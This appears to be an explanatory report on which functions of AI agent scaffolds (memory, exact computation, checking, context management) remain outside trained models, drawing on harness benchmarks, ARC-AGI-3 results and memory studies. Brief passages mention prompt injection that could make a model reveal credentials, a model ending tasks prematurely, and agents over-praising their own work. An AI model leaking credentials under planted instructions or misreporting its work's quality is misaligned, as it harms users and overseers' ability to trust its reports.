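# Functions That Still Sit Outside Trained AI Models: Memory, Learning, Exact Computation and Coordination

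## What a scaffold does and how its functions move into a model

An AI agent is a computer system that works through a task in many steps, such as repairing a program or compiling a report from a dozen files. Its central component is a large language model, a neural network that reads and writes text. Ordinary software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, supplies instructions, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and records what has happened. Since 2022, developers have trained models to do on their own much of what scaffolds used to make them do. Memory between sessions, learning after release, exact computation, independent checking and the running of many agents at once have stayed outside the model. To judge what current AI lacks, one has to know whether each function remains outside because a model cannot take it over or only because nobody has needed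 or wanted it to.

### The parts of an agent

A language model processes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. It computes a probability for every token that might come next in a sequence. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, set during training. The weights normally stay fixed after release, so conversations don't change them. The model can therefore use only information in its weights or in the text it is currently processing. The maximum length of that text is called the context window, and the largest windows now hold about a million tokens.

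*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as "model + harness". It assigns prompt templates, context assembly, access to tools and files, permissions, budget limits and error recovery to the harness.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program whose tests fail. The scaffold builds a first prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds only with text, which may include a plan. Part of the text is a tool call, which names a tool (here a command line) and gives its input (the command that runs the tests) in an agreed format. The scaffold recognizes the format, checks that its rules allow the command, and runs it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. It adds the output, including the line where a test failed, to the history and calls the model again with the longer prompt. Over the next rounds, the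 model produces a call to open the file, then one to edit it, then one to rerun the tests. The loop ends when the model produces an answer with no tool call.

On each of those calls, the model cannot access earlier turns, so the scaffold has to send the whole history again, according to *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth prompt runs to 200,000. On long tasks the history outgrows the context window, and part of it has to be dropped, shortened or stored elsewhere.

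Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that divides this work among three components: a session log that records every event, a loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls, and the sandbox. The loop calls every tool the same way, sending a name and an input and getting back a string of text. If the sandbox crashes, the loop passes the failure to the model as a tool error. If the loop crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event.

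### Two functions that moved

Absorption occurs when a trained model begins to perform by itself a function that the scaffold used to provide. Step-by-step reasoning is probably the clearest example. In 2022, developers had to prompt a model to reason through a problem. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, an essay for the engineering newsletter Latent Space, dates the change to late 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering without being prompted to.

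Researchers have since moved scaffold functions into models deliberately. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) describes models trained with a scaffold that made them plan and then solve in mathematics, and draft and then verify in law. It reports that after training, the models did as well or better with the scaffold switched off. On a legal benchmark, switching it back on could make results worse. The trained model already compared candidate criminal charges in both directions, and the scaffold overwhelmed that comparison with retrieved examples that often clustered around obvious but wrong charges.

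Tool use took longer to move into models. ReAct, which appeared in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, relied entirely on a prompt that had the model reason, act, observe the result and repeat. Toolformer, published by Meta in February 2023, was an early hint that training could teach tool use. According to *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), AgentTuning and FireAct fine-tuned (further trained) small models that same year on records of GPT-4 working as an agent. In May 2025 OpenAI announced codex-1, a coding model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. McAteer treats codex-1 as the fulfillment of Toolformer's idea.

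Prompted reasoning had needed only an instruction, which became unnecessary once training made the reasoning habitual. Tool use has moved into the model only in part. A current model produces well-formed commands at sensible moments with little coaching, but a computer outside it still has to run them.

### Policy and resource

Every function of a scaffold has two parts, a policy and a resource. The policy is the choice of when and how to use the function, which training can teach. The resource is the store, processor or extra running copy of the model that carries the function out. For example, a model can learn when to save a note and how to word it, but something must still store the note after the context window is cleared.

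| Function | Policy | Resource |
|---|---|---|
| Memory between sessions | What to save, when to look it up | A file, database or other store |
| Learning after release | Which experience to learn from | A store of lessons, or a training process that changes the weights without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities |
| Exact computation | When to hand a calculation over, and in what form | A processor running a program |
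| Independent checking | When to ask for a check, how to act on the verdict | A separate program or a second running copy |
| Coordination of many agents | How to divide the task, which a trained orchestrator learns | The extra running copies and the channel between them |

Anthropic gives an example in which the resource stays fixed while the policy improves. The resource was a folder for notes, which successive Claude models used while playing Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had got no further than the game's second town. Its folder held 31 files, two of which covered caterpillar Pokémon in almost the same words. At the same step count, Opus 4.6 had ten files sorted into directories, a list of lessons from its own failures and three gym badges. The notes had clearly improved, but they cannot account for all of the badges, because the later model is better at most things.

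### McAteer's claim and the Harness-Bench result

In August 2026, McAteer generalized from cases like these, claiming that models keep absorbing the scaffold's functions into their weights and that engineers then delete those parts of the scaffold. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt (the standing instructions) from its coding agent Claude Code for its more advanced models. An earlier deletion involved a workaround for Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up tasks prematurely as it neared the end of its context window. Engineers had the scaffold clear the window and restart the work from a handoff note. Opus 4.5 did not have this tendency, so the resets became what Anthropic called "dead weight." OpenAI has also trained a model to perform compaction, which replaces a long working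 history with a shorter version.

The parts that engineers removed were all policy, meaning instructions and a workaround for a bad habit, rather than a store or a processor. McAteer expects memory and the orchestration of many agents to be removed next, but the essay does not separate the part of each that training can supply from the part it cannot.

The same essay argues that the scaffold still matters a great deal today, citing Harness-Bench. Yao and colleagues ran six scaffolds with eight models each on the same 106 tasks, 5,088 runs in all, and averaged each scaffold's score over the eight models. The averages ranged from 52.4 to 76.2, which McAteer mistakenly describes as the range for one model in different scaffolds. The 23.8-point gap is between the averages for NanoBot and OpenClaw, and no single model necessarily shows it. The score also multiplies task completion by another language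 model's rating of how well the run proceeded. On completion alone, the two scaffolds scored 81.6% and 60.0%.

A later version of Harness-Bench, with 300 tasks, gives figures for single models. On the 274 general tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 66.5 and 73.1 across seven scaffolds, while Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, scored between 25.9 and 65.1. One reason for Qwen's trouble was that it called tools that did not exist. In 261 inspected runs under Goose, its worst scaffold, it made 69 calls to tools that Goose does not offer, nearly all of them to a file reader; other models read the files through the command line. *HarnessX* (2026), which improves scaffolds automatically, also found a larger effect for the weaker model. On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, better scaffolds added 44.0 points for a 9-billion-weight model and 11.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This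 is roughly the pattern to expect if models absorb scaffold functions as they improve.

On harder tasks, though, results still vary with the scaffold, even for very strong models. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. With the scaffold OpenHands, Claude solved 36 and GPT 31. With a leaner scaffold, PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT 38, so the ranking reversed.

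Their reading of the run records helps explain why. In 180 of the 192 failures they coded, the model started the response itself, which suggests that recovery from errors has largely moved into the model. But the model did not always receive information about the failure. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs on two benchmarks were blocked by a final command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra mostly set its own limits. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical failures. It stopped 55 runs this way, 48 of them when the model Kimi K3 kept sending an edit without the required content.

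So some of the difference between scaffolds comes from scaffolds that hinder the model. A range of scores therefore does not measure how much of an agent is outside the model, and it does not support McAteer's interpretation that half the agent is the harness. The size of the effect also depends heavily on what researchers compare. *How good is your harness?* found that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, picking the best scaffold improved results about as much as picking the best model. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two models and three scaffolds. It found that pass rates for the same model differed by only 0 to 8 points, but tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of forty.

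### Why a function may stay outside

There may be a limit in principle to how much of a scaffold's function a model can absorb. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) wrapped small models in search procedures and then trained models of the same size on records of the searches. On the harder procedures, the trained models never matched the scaffolded ones. On competition mathematics, a scaffold that called Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion weights) 85 times per problem reached 43.6%, while the trained copy, answering in one pass, leveled off near 36%.

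They also proved a result about a simpler task: deciding whether any route leads from point *s* to point *t* in a network of *N* points joined by one-way links. The scaffold queries the model only about whether a direct link joins two given points. It keeps a list of the points reached so far and works outward from *s*, which takes at most *N*² queries and a record whose size grows in proportion to *N*. Without the scaffold, the model must answer from the full map. If it has a fixed number of layers and can write only a short chain of reasoning, whose length grows with the logarithm of the input size, it cannot get every network right. This result depends on a widely believed conjecture of complexity theory (NL ⊄ TC⁰, roughly that shallow circuits cannot solve every problem in a class whose hardest members include route-finding). The chain of reasoning does not help enough because there are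 so few possible short chains that a shallow circuit could check them all in parallel.

The proof covers only models of fixed depth that reason briefly, so it need not apply to models that are deeper or reason for longer. In an arithmetic experiment with 20-step calculations, a model that had learned to write out at least 19 of the steps performed as well as its scaffolded version. A model with 4 billion weights closed the gap on competition mathematics.

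That last result also illustrates the next reason, which is cost. If a larger model can absorb what a smaller one does in 85 calls, the choice between them depends on which is cheaper to train and run. A scaffold can stay in use for years because it is cheaper, even if nothing prevents a model from taking over its function.

Often a function stays in the scaffold because no one has yet trained the model to perform it. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to move entire specialized scaffolds into a 9-billion-weight model. Earlier work they knew of had moved only single mechanisms. During training, a second agent with the specialized scaffold's guidance reviewed each response before it took effect and corrected it where needed. The model then trained on the corrected records. Its average success over spreadsheet work, app use and chemistry was 23.3% at the start and 41.7% with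 the specialized scaffolds attached. After training, with those scaffolds removed, it was 44.3%, and the model used 27% to 86% fewer tokens per task. A minimal scaffold with a single command-line tool stayed in place throughout, so training moved the policy into the model but not the resource.

Finally, developers may deliberately keep a function outside the model. In Anthropic's hosted service, model-written code runs in a sandbox that cannot reach access credentials, because malicious instructions in a document could otherwise lead the model to reveal them. Greater model capability is no reason to remove this separation. Even McAteer exempts permissions from absorption, arguing that a model that has absorbed its permissions "has dissolved" them.

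### Three tests

One way to tell these reasons apart for a given function is to remove the component, keep spending the same, and see whether performance holds. An engineer at Anthropic came close to running this test in March 2026, on a system that built web applications with three agents: a planner, a builder and an evaluator. Cutting many parts at once failed to match the original results and made it hard to see which parts mattered, so the engineer removed them one at a time. With Opus 4.6, the system no longer needed to divide the work into short sprints. It still needed the planner, because without it the builder produced applications with fewer features. The evaluator was worth its cost only on work at the edge of what the model could do alone. The engineer concluded that the space of useful scaffolds shifts as models improve but does not shrink, which differs from McAteer's picture.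 However, the engineer did not hold cost equal. In an early comparison, the full system cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, so the comparison does not show what the single agent would have done with the same money.

Another test is whether anyone has trained the function into a model, at any scale. *Harness-Zero* shows this for much of the routine of tool use, in a model with 9 billion weights. That success rules out a limit in principle for larger models of the same kind. A failure proves much less, since Gai and colleagues' models of the same size failed where bigger ones succeeded. Where nobody has tried, the question is open.

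The remaining test is whether the function would still serve its purpose inside the model. Planning would, but a spending limit would not if the model could waive it. Checking is harder to classify. The Anthropic engineer found that agents tend to praise their own work, and that making a separate evaluator skeptical was far easier than making the builder self-critical. But the evaluator was also a Claude model, with different instructions, so separating the roles and contexts helped without requiring different weights.

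## Keeping track within one long task: the ARC-AGI-3 results

During a long task, an agent has to keep track of what it has tried and worked out. The scaffold determines how much of that earlier work the next prompt contains. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests for AI, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of unfamiliar games with two scaffolds that differ mainly in how much earlier work they include. Astra's best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. Neither scaffold contains hints about the games, so the comparison is much cleaner than one between two coding scaffolds that differ in many ways.

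### The games and the scoring

Each game in the ARC-AGI-3 test shows the player a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and the game waits until the player acts. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that there are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the keys do, which shapes matter and what counts as winning. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. A player who learns on level 1 that a certain click rotates an arm may need that fact much later.

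Agents score higher when they complete levels in fewer actions. For each completed level, the foundation divides a human baseline *h*, roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished that level, by the agent's number of actions, *a*. The level's score is (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, however long it runs.

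Humans can solve all of the games in the sense that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level. The foundation required this before considering a game for inclusion, but OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The foundation already knew that a scaffold could raise scores on some games. With one built at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0.0% on another game with or without the scaffold. The foundation did not want to measure the human ingenuity behind a scaffold, so it chose the same minimal scaffold for every model, with no added tools.

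### What each scaffold carries forward

On each turn, a reasoning model such as Astra usually produces hidden reasoning, which can be long, and a visible reply that contains the next action. ARC Prize's Standard scaffold carries forward only the reply. Its prompt includes the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn," and the model can add any notes to that reply. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes Astra's notes as unusually precise and dense. One entry, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

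The other scaffold, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the hidden reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the history grows too long, the adapter uses compaction.

ARC Prize introduced the Provider Adapter after OpenAI challenged an earlier result. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had scored 7.8% with the official scaffold, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the scaffold. The scaffold discarded the hidden reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 40 grids.

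OpenAI then switched on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Retained reasoning keeps the model's hidden reasoning in the history, and compaction summarizes old history instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark, but considered general settings fair if they are available to every customer of the API (the interface through which outside software uses a model). Different companies' models would then run under different settings, which Chollet thought acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

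### Astra's scores by reasoning effort

The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it replies. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of this setting on the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish but has to send to the companies' servers.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
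|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points at max effort to 80 at low. By policy, ARC Prize uses a single test run rather than an average, so differences of a point or two among the Provider Adapter scores mean little.

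The Standard runs performed worse even though they cost more at every setting. This comparison is close to the test of removing a component while keeping spending the same. On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run still cost about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

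With the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI systems could finish the games. It now finds that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules.

ARC Prize reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard scaffold is used to compare all companies' models through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter score shows how well a model does with the context-management features its own developer designed for it.

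### A missing ability or discarded work

Before OpenAI's July result, it was natural to attribute the low scores to the models themselves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported the findings as a list of flaws in the models. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* took Sol's 7.8% as a sign of weak fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new kinds of problems. When Astra reached 99.9%, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credited the scaffold.

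If the models could not learn a new game, giving them back their own earlier reasoning should help very little, because that reasoning would not contain the rules. Large gains would have to come from people adding strategies to the scaffold, as with the Duke scaffold, which succeeded on one game and failed on another. If the notes-only scaffold was instead discarding work the model had already done, returning that work should close most of the gap, and the model should need fewer tokens because it would no longer repeat itself. Other ways of keeping the history should work about as well.

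The results for Astra fit the second account much better, since the gap nearly closed with about half the tokens. Some evidence suggests that another way of keeping the history also works. An agent built with Strands Agents, a software toolkit, reached 99.95% while keeping the history in a log outside the context window and retrieving only the relevant parts. Its design draws on PRO-LONG, a scaffold in which the model can also run code, so the log may not be the only reason for the score.

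The Standard scores include an odd result that points the same way. Astra scored higher with reasoning effort set to none (35.2%) than with it set to low (17.5%), possibly because with hidden reasoning switched off, the model works things out in its visible reply, which the scaffold keeps. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result, and one run per setting is thin evidence. Retained reasoning also seems to be only part of why the Provider Adapter helps. With effort set to none, there should be little or no hidden reasoning to retain, but the adapter still raised the score to 96.7%. Its treatment of old history presumably matters a good deal, but neither the Astra figures nor the Sol figures separate that effect from the effect of retained reasoning.

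The models' own abilities still account for some of the differences. Even with both settings on and access to its earlier reasoning, Sol reached only 38.3%, about 60 points below Astra. The two scores come from different sets of games. ARC Prize described the public set as easier than the semi-private one in its launch paper, but describes it as harder in its current testing policy. Under that policy, scores on the two sets count as consistent if they are within 15 points of each other, so the choice of games probably explains only a small part of the gap.

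Ability also affects how much a model loses when it has only its notes. The prompt tells every model what the scaffold will carry forward, and any model can write all of its conclusions in the reply. Scores under these conditions have risen quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives December scores on the Standard scaffold of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. With a provider adapter, which lets the models keep their reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 97.5%. The gap between these two models grows from 2.5 points to 20.5 when they lose their reasoning. For the strongest models, the Standard score therefore seems to depend largely on how well a model writes notes for a later call that has little other information.

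OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about whether a test of general intelligence should include that skill. OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard scaffold removes something they have learned to rely on. ARC Prize holds that a general intelligence should manage without it. However, the human testers could remember their earlier thoughts, so the Provider Adapter is closer to their conditions in that respect.

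Constantin's headline is therefore only half right. The 99.9% result did depend on a store outside the model, but that store held the record of the game and Astra's own work on it. The 62.7% result also depended on an outside store, because without one Astra would not even have had its notes.

### Compaction as a trained skill

Retained reasoning makes the history longer, which increases the need for compaction in long tasks. When the history nears a set length, the model condenses it, and the scaffold starts the next call from the condensed version. In one of these games, a good condensed version would keep the rules found so far, the current position and the plan, and leave out dozens of old grids.

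The hard part is judging which details will matter later. OpenAI has trained models to do this. McAteer quotes OpenAI's launch description of its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows through compaction." The description doesn't cover how the training worked. One obvious method would be reinforcement learning on tasks too long for a single window, with a reward only for the finished result. Summaries that omitted something important would then tend to cause failure, so training would make them rarer.

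McAteer counts this as absorption, and this is true of the policy, since the weights now encode a learned skill of choosing what to keep and continuing from a shortened history. But the condensed history differs for every task, and something outside the weights has to hold it between calls. The same is true of the hidden reasoning. To retain it, a developer using OpenAI's API sends the previous response's identifier, and OpenAI's software supplies the reasoning from that response.

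*ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the best general ideas from scaffolds would move behind the companies' APIs and eventually into their models, as step-by-step reasoning did with o1. Retained reasoning and compaction have moved behind the APIs. They can look like properties of the model to a customer, but the saved state is kept in ordinary software and storage that are also behind the API.

Even with a well-trained model, compaction can leave out a detail that later matters. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the example of why an attempted fix failed. It introduces an alternative for Codex in which Astra keeps notes across context windows and can search the earlier windows for details it never wrote down, such as a test result. This newer design relies more on storage outside the model than compaction does, contrary to McAteer's expectation that memory will be among the next functions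 to move into the weights.

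## Remembering between sessions: notes and databases outside the model

The searchable notes in Codex carry work from one context window to the next within a task. When a user comes back a week later with a new request, the model starts with the same weights and none of the earlier conversation. Anything the assistant remembers about that user has to come from outside the model, and in the products of 2026 it comes mostly from text that ordinary software has saved. MemGPT, a 2023 research system, was an early design of this kind. It moved information between the context window and a larger outside store, much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk.

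### One remembered fact

Anthropic's documentation page *Memory tool* gives the example of a user who asks Claude to remember that a customer, Acme Corp, prefers email follow-ups. Suppose the user is talking to a sales assistant built on Claude. When the memory tool is on, Anthropic's API adds an instruction to the prompt for the model to check its memory directory first and to assume that its context could disappear at any moment. The model produces a call to list the directory, which is still empty, and then a call to create a file, perhaps named customers.txt, with one line about Acme.

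The developer's application carries out the calls, and the developer chooses where to store the file, such as on a disk, in a database or in encrypted cloud storage. Later conversations can draw only on that line.

Two weeks later, the user asks for a message to Acme about a late delivery. The model again lists the directory, and the application returns the names and sizes of the files. The model has to choose which files to open by their names, so it may miss a badly named one. It requests customers.txt, and the application returns the contents. The fact now takes up a few tokens in the context window, so the model can draft an email instead of suggesting a phone call. If Acme's preference later changes, the model can issue a command to replace the old line or delete the file.

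Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses the same approach. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session begins with a fresh context window, and two kinds of text carry knowledge over. The user writes standing instructions in files named CLAUDE.md, and Claude writes its own notes from the user's corrections and preferences.

ChatGPT's memory relies less on saving notes during a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version, from April 2024, saved a note during a chat, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July." The note stayed unchanged after July. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that writes notes from past chats without waiting for a request. The version OpenAI began releasing in June 2026 also revises notes as time passes. After the trip, it changes the note to record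 that the user went to Singapore in July 2026, so a later request for takeout brings up restaurants near home.

These notes are stored on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says ChatGPT may draw on past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. ChatGPT looks for relevant details in these sources only when they are likely to improve the answer, and it may list the sources below the reply. As with Claude, the details must be included in the model's input.

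OpenAI's own tests show large gains from better management of the notes. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, recall of facts rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, and the score for keeping answers correct as time passes rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. OpenAI compared whole products from different years, so some of the gain may come from better models.

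### Finding the right note

As files and chats accumulate, the relevant one becomes harder to find. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests this with records of agents working on customized websites, including a shop, a forum and an office-services system. It has 451 questions that an experienced colleague could answer, such as which steps a task requires or which error keeps coming up. In the larger version, a memory system takes in about 500 records for each question, some 115 million tokens, which is far more than fits in a context window. It then passes at most 200,000 tokens to a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which writes the answer.

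Without any memory, the small model answered 1.3% of the questions correctly. The most common way to search a memory store is by similarity. Software turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on similar subjects, and returns the passages closest to the question. The best standard system of this type reached 48.5%, averaged over the two versions of the test. OpenAI's Codex, searching the records as ordinary files, reached 69.3%. With added instructions and search tools, it reached 72.5% but took about two minutes per question, while the similarity search took a fraction of a second.

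Much of the difference probably arises because the search missed relevant passages. When Wu and colleagues gave the same small model the passages that human annotators had marked as relevant, along with summaries of the procedures in them, it answered 82.5% of the questions correctly. That figure leaves out questions built on a false premise, so it is not exactly comparable, but it suggests the model could have used the evidence if the search had found it. Codex's result suggests a strong model can do much of the searching itself, given files and time to search them.

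### Notes that are out of date or go unused

A search can also return a note that is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, asks how to recover from a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, so nothing in it marks the old note as wrong. Searching by similarity makes this worse, because a question about commuting resembles the cycling note more than the one about the leg. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a method for tracking which notes depend on which, also points out that a relevant note may be out of date. It adds that old notes should not simply be deleted, since a user may ask about the past.

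The benchmark contains 400 such changes, hidden in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of the test's categories, the new message concerns the same fact, such as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In the others, as with the leg, a change in one fact undermines another. For each change, Chao and colleagues ask a direct question (does the user still cycle to work?), a question with a false premise (a request for a maintenance plan that assumes the user still rides every day) and an ordinary request (a commuting plan for the week). The table averages the scores over both kinds of change.

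| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole history in context | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, shortened history in context | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini's input included both messages, so a failed search cannot explain its errors. When asked directly, it usually recognized the change, but it still went along with the user's outdated assumption. LightMem, an existing memory system, had a related problem when it stored new information. The outdated note was among the three it retrieved for comparison in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those outdated notes for an update. Without an update, both versions stayed in the store, and the answer depended on which one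 was used.

CUPMem is the researchers' own prototype. It resolves conflicts when it stores new information, marking each affected note as current, outdated or uncertain. It also checks related areas of the user's life, not only the fact that changed. With the same small model, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, and much of the improvement comes from rejecting false premises. On ordinary requests, which are probably closest to daily use, CUPMem still did much worse than Gemini did with no memory system. Better record-keeping seems to help a lot with some failures, but it does not replace a model that can infer how a broken leg affects a commute.

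Even a correct and current note may have no effect. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports a pilot in which agents had the right fact in context and failed to act on it in 45% to 53% of cases, depending on the implementation. It also notes that such mistakes matter more when an agent acts than when it chats, because one that relies on a customer's old address may ship a parcel there.

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further in *MemTrace*, arguing that the main bottleneck is using the evidence rather than retrieving it. They tested 13 memory systems on 835 facts and distractors about 20 simulated users, asking about each fact repeatedly as the history grew. In the failures they examined, the evidence was retrievable about ten times as often as it was missing. But they counted evidence as retrievable if a separate, simple search could find the conversation containing it, whether or not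 the memory system under test had found it. Most of the systems also passed their evidence to GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by the standards of 2026, so the ratio may reflect that model's limits as much as those of the memory systems. The histories are also far shorter than those in LongMemEval-V2, where finding the evidence was clearly a large part of the difficulty.

A more robust result is that, late in the histories, every system answered fewer than 20% of the questions about how a fact had changed, although several answered over 40% of those about its current state.

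### "A memo, not true memory"

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) argues that an agent's memory would still lack something even if search worked perfectly and every note was current. The paper compares this memory to a diary. A person who has written down a lesson benefits from it only after opening the diary at the right page, whereas a person who has absorbed the lesson can apply it anywhere. An agent with frozen weights always has to look the lesson up, because its thousandth session begins with the same model as its first and only the notes have grown.

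They support this with a theorem about combining concepts. Take *k* concepts, which form *N* = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, and suppose the agent must learn what each pair produces. Its store holds the answers for *n* pairs, and it gets all of those right. On the remaining pairs, the frozen model works from stored examples and is right at most a fraction *a* of the time. Its overall accuracy is then at most

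*n*/*N* + (1 − *n*/*N*)*a*.

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If *a* is 60% and the target is 90%, the store must hold answers for three-quarters of the pairs, or 3,713. With 200 concepts it must hold 14,925, about four times as many. If a system can represent the underlying rule and learns it by changing its weights, the number of examples it needs depends on the rule's complexity. If that complexity grows in proportion to the number of concepts, doubling the concepts roughly doubles the examples needed.

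The theorem depends almost entirely on *a*. If the frozen model can work out the rule from a few examples in its prompt, *a* reaches 90% and the extra storage becomes unnecessary. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the limit to apply mainly to rules that were rare or absent in training, such as a company's own legal conventions or a medical protocol issued after training. That is plausible, but they have not measured *a* for a leading model in such a field, and models keep getting better at picking up rules from examples.

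They also accept that a note can state a general rule. An agent that has dealt with Acme and a dozen similar firms could write that small suppliers prefer email, then apply this to a firm it has never met. So the claim that stored cases never become rules is too strong for the system as a whole. But a model with frozen weights, by definition, performs exactly as it did before when it doesn't have the note. How much this matters in practice depends on how often the note doesn't reach the model or the model doesn't use it, and the benchmarks suggest that both are common.

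### The case that the memory itself can learn

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) takes the opposite position, that an agent can keep learning while its weights stay fixed. It proposes two loops. In the first, the system adds, merges, corrects and retires notes based on experience. In the second, it uses results on later tasks to change its rules for managing the notes, so that it gets better at deciding what to save. On this view, the learner is the model together with its managed store of notes, so what the model can do alone is irrelevant.

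Under the paper's standard, this counts as learning only if a piece of experience stays in the store, reaches the context window when needed, enters into the model's reasoning and improves the result. To measure the benefit, researchers run the same agent on the same task with its accumulated memory and again with that memory reset, then subtract the second score from the first. They also have to keep the model, tools and computing budget equal, since a longer prompt or extra reasoning could raise the score without any learning.

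By this standard, the paper's own experiment went badly. Mem0, an existing system that uses a language model to decide what to keep, processed a series of training dialogues. At intervals, a 30-billion-weight Qwen model answered the same 50 questions with and without the memory. After 64 dialogues, the memory raised scores by 7.1 points on average. It lowered them by 10.4 points after 128 dialogues and by 13.9 after 256. The store had stopped growing at about 3,900 tokens, so it had not simply become too large to read. Periodically merging the notes cut the store by about half, but the final scores were still worse than with no memory.

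The experiment tested only one memory system, Mem0, with one mid-sized model. Mem0 does not revise its own rules in response to results, so the experiment did not test the second loop. But it does show that a growing collection of notes can make an agent worse, even when a language model chooses what to store.

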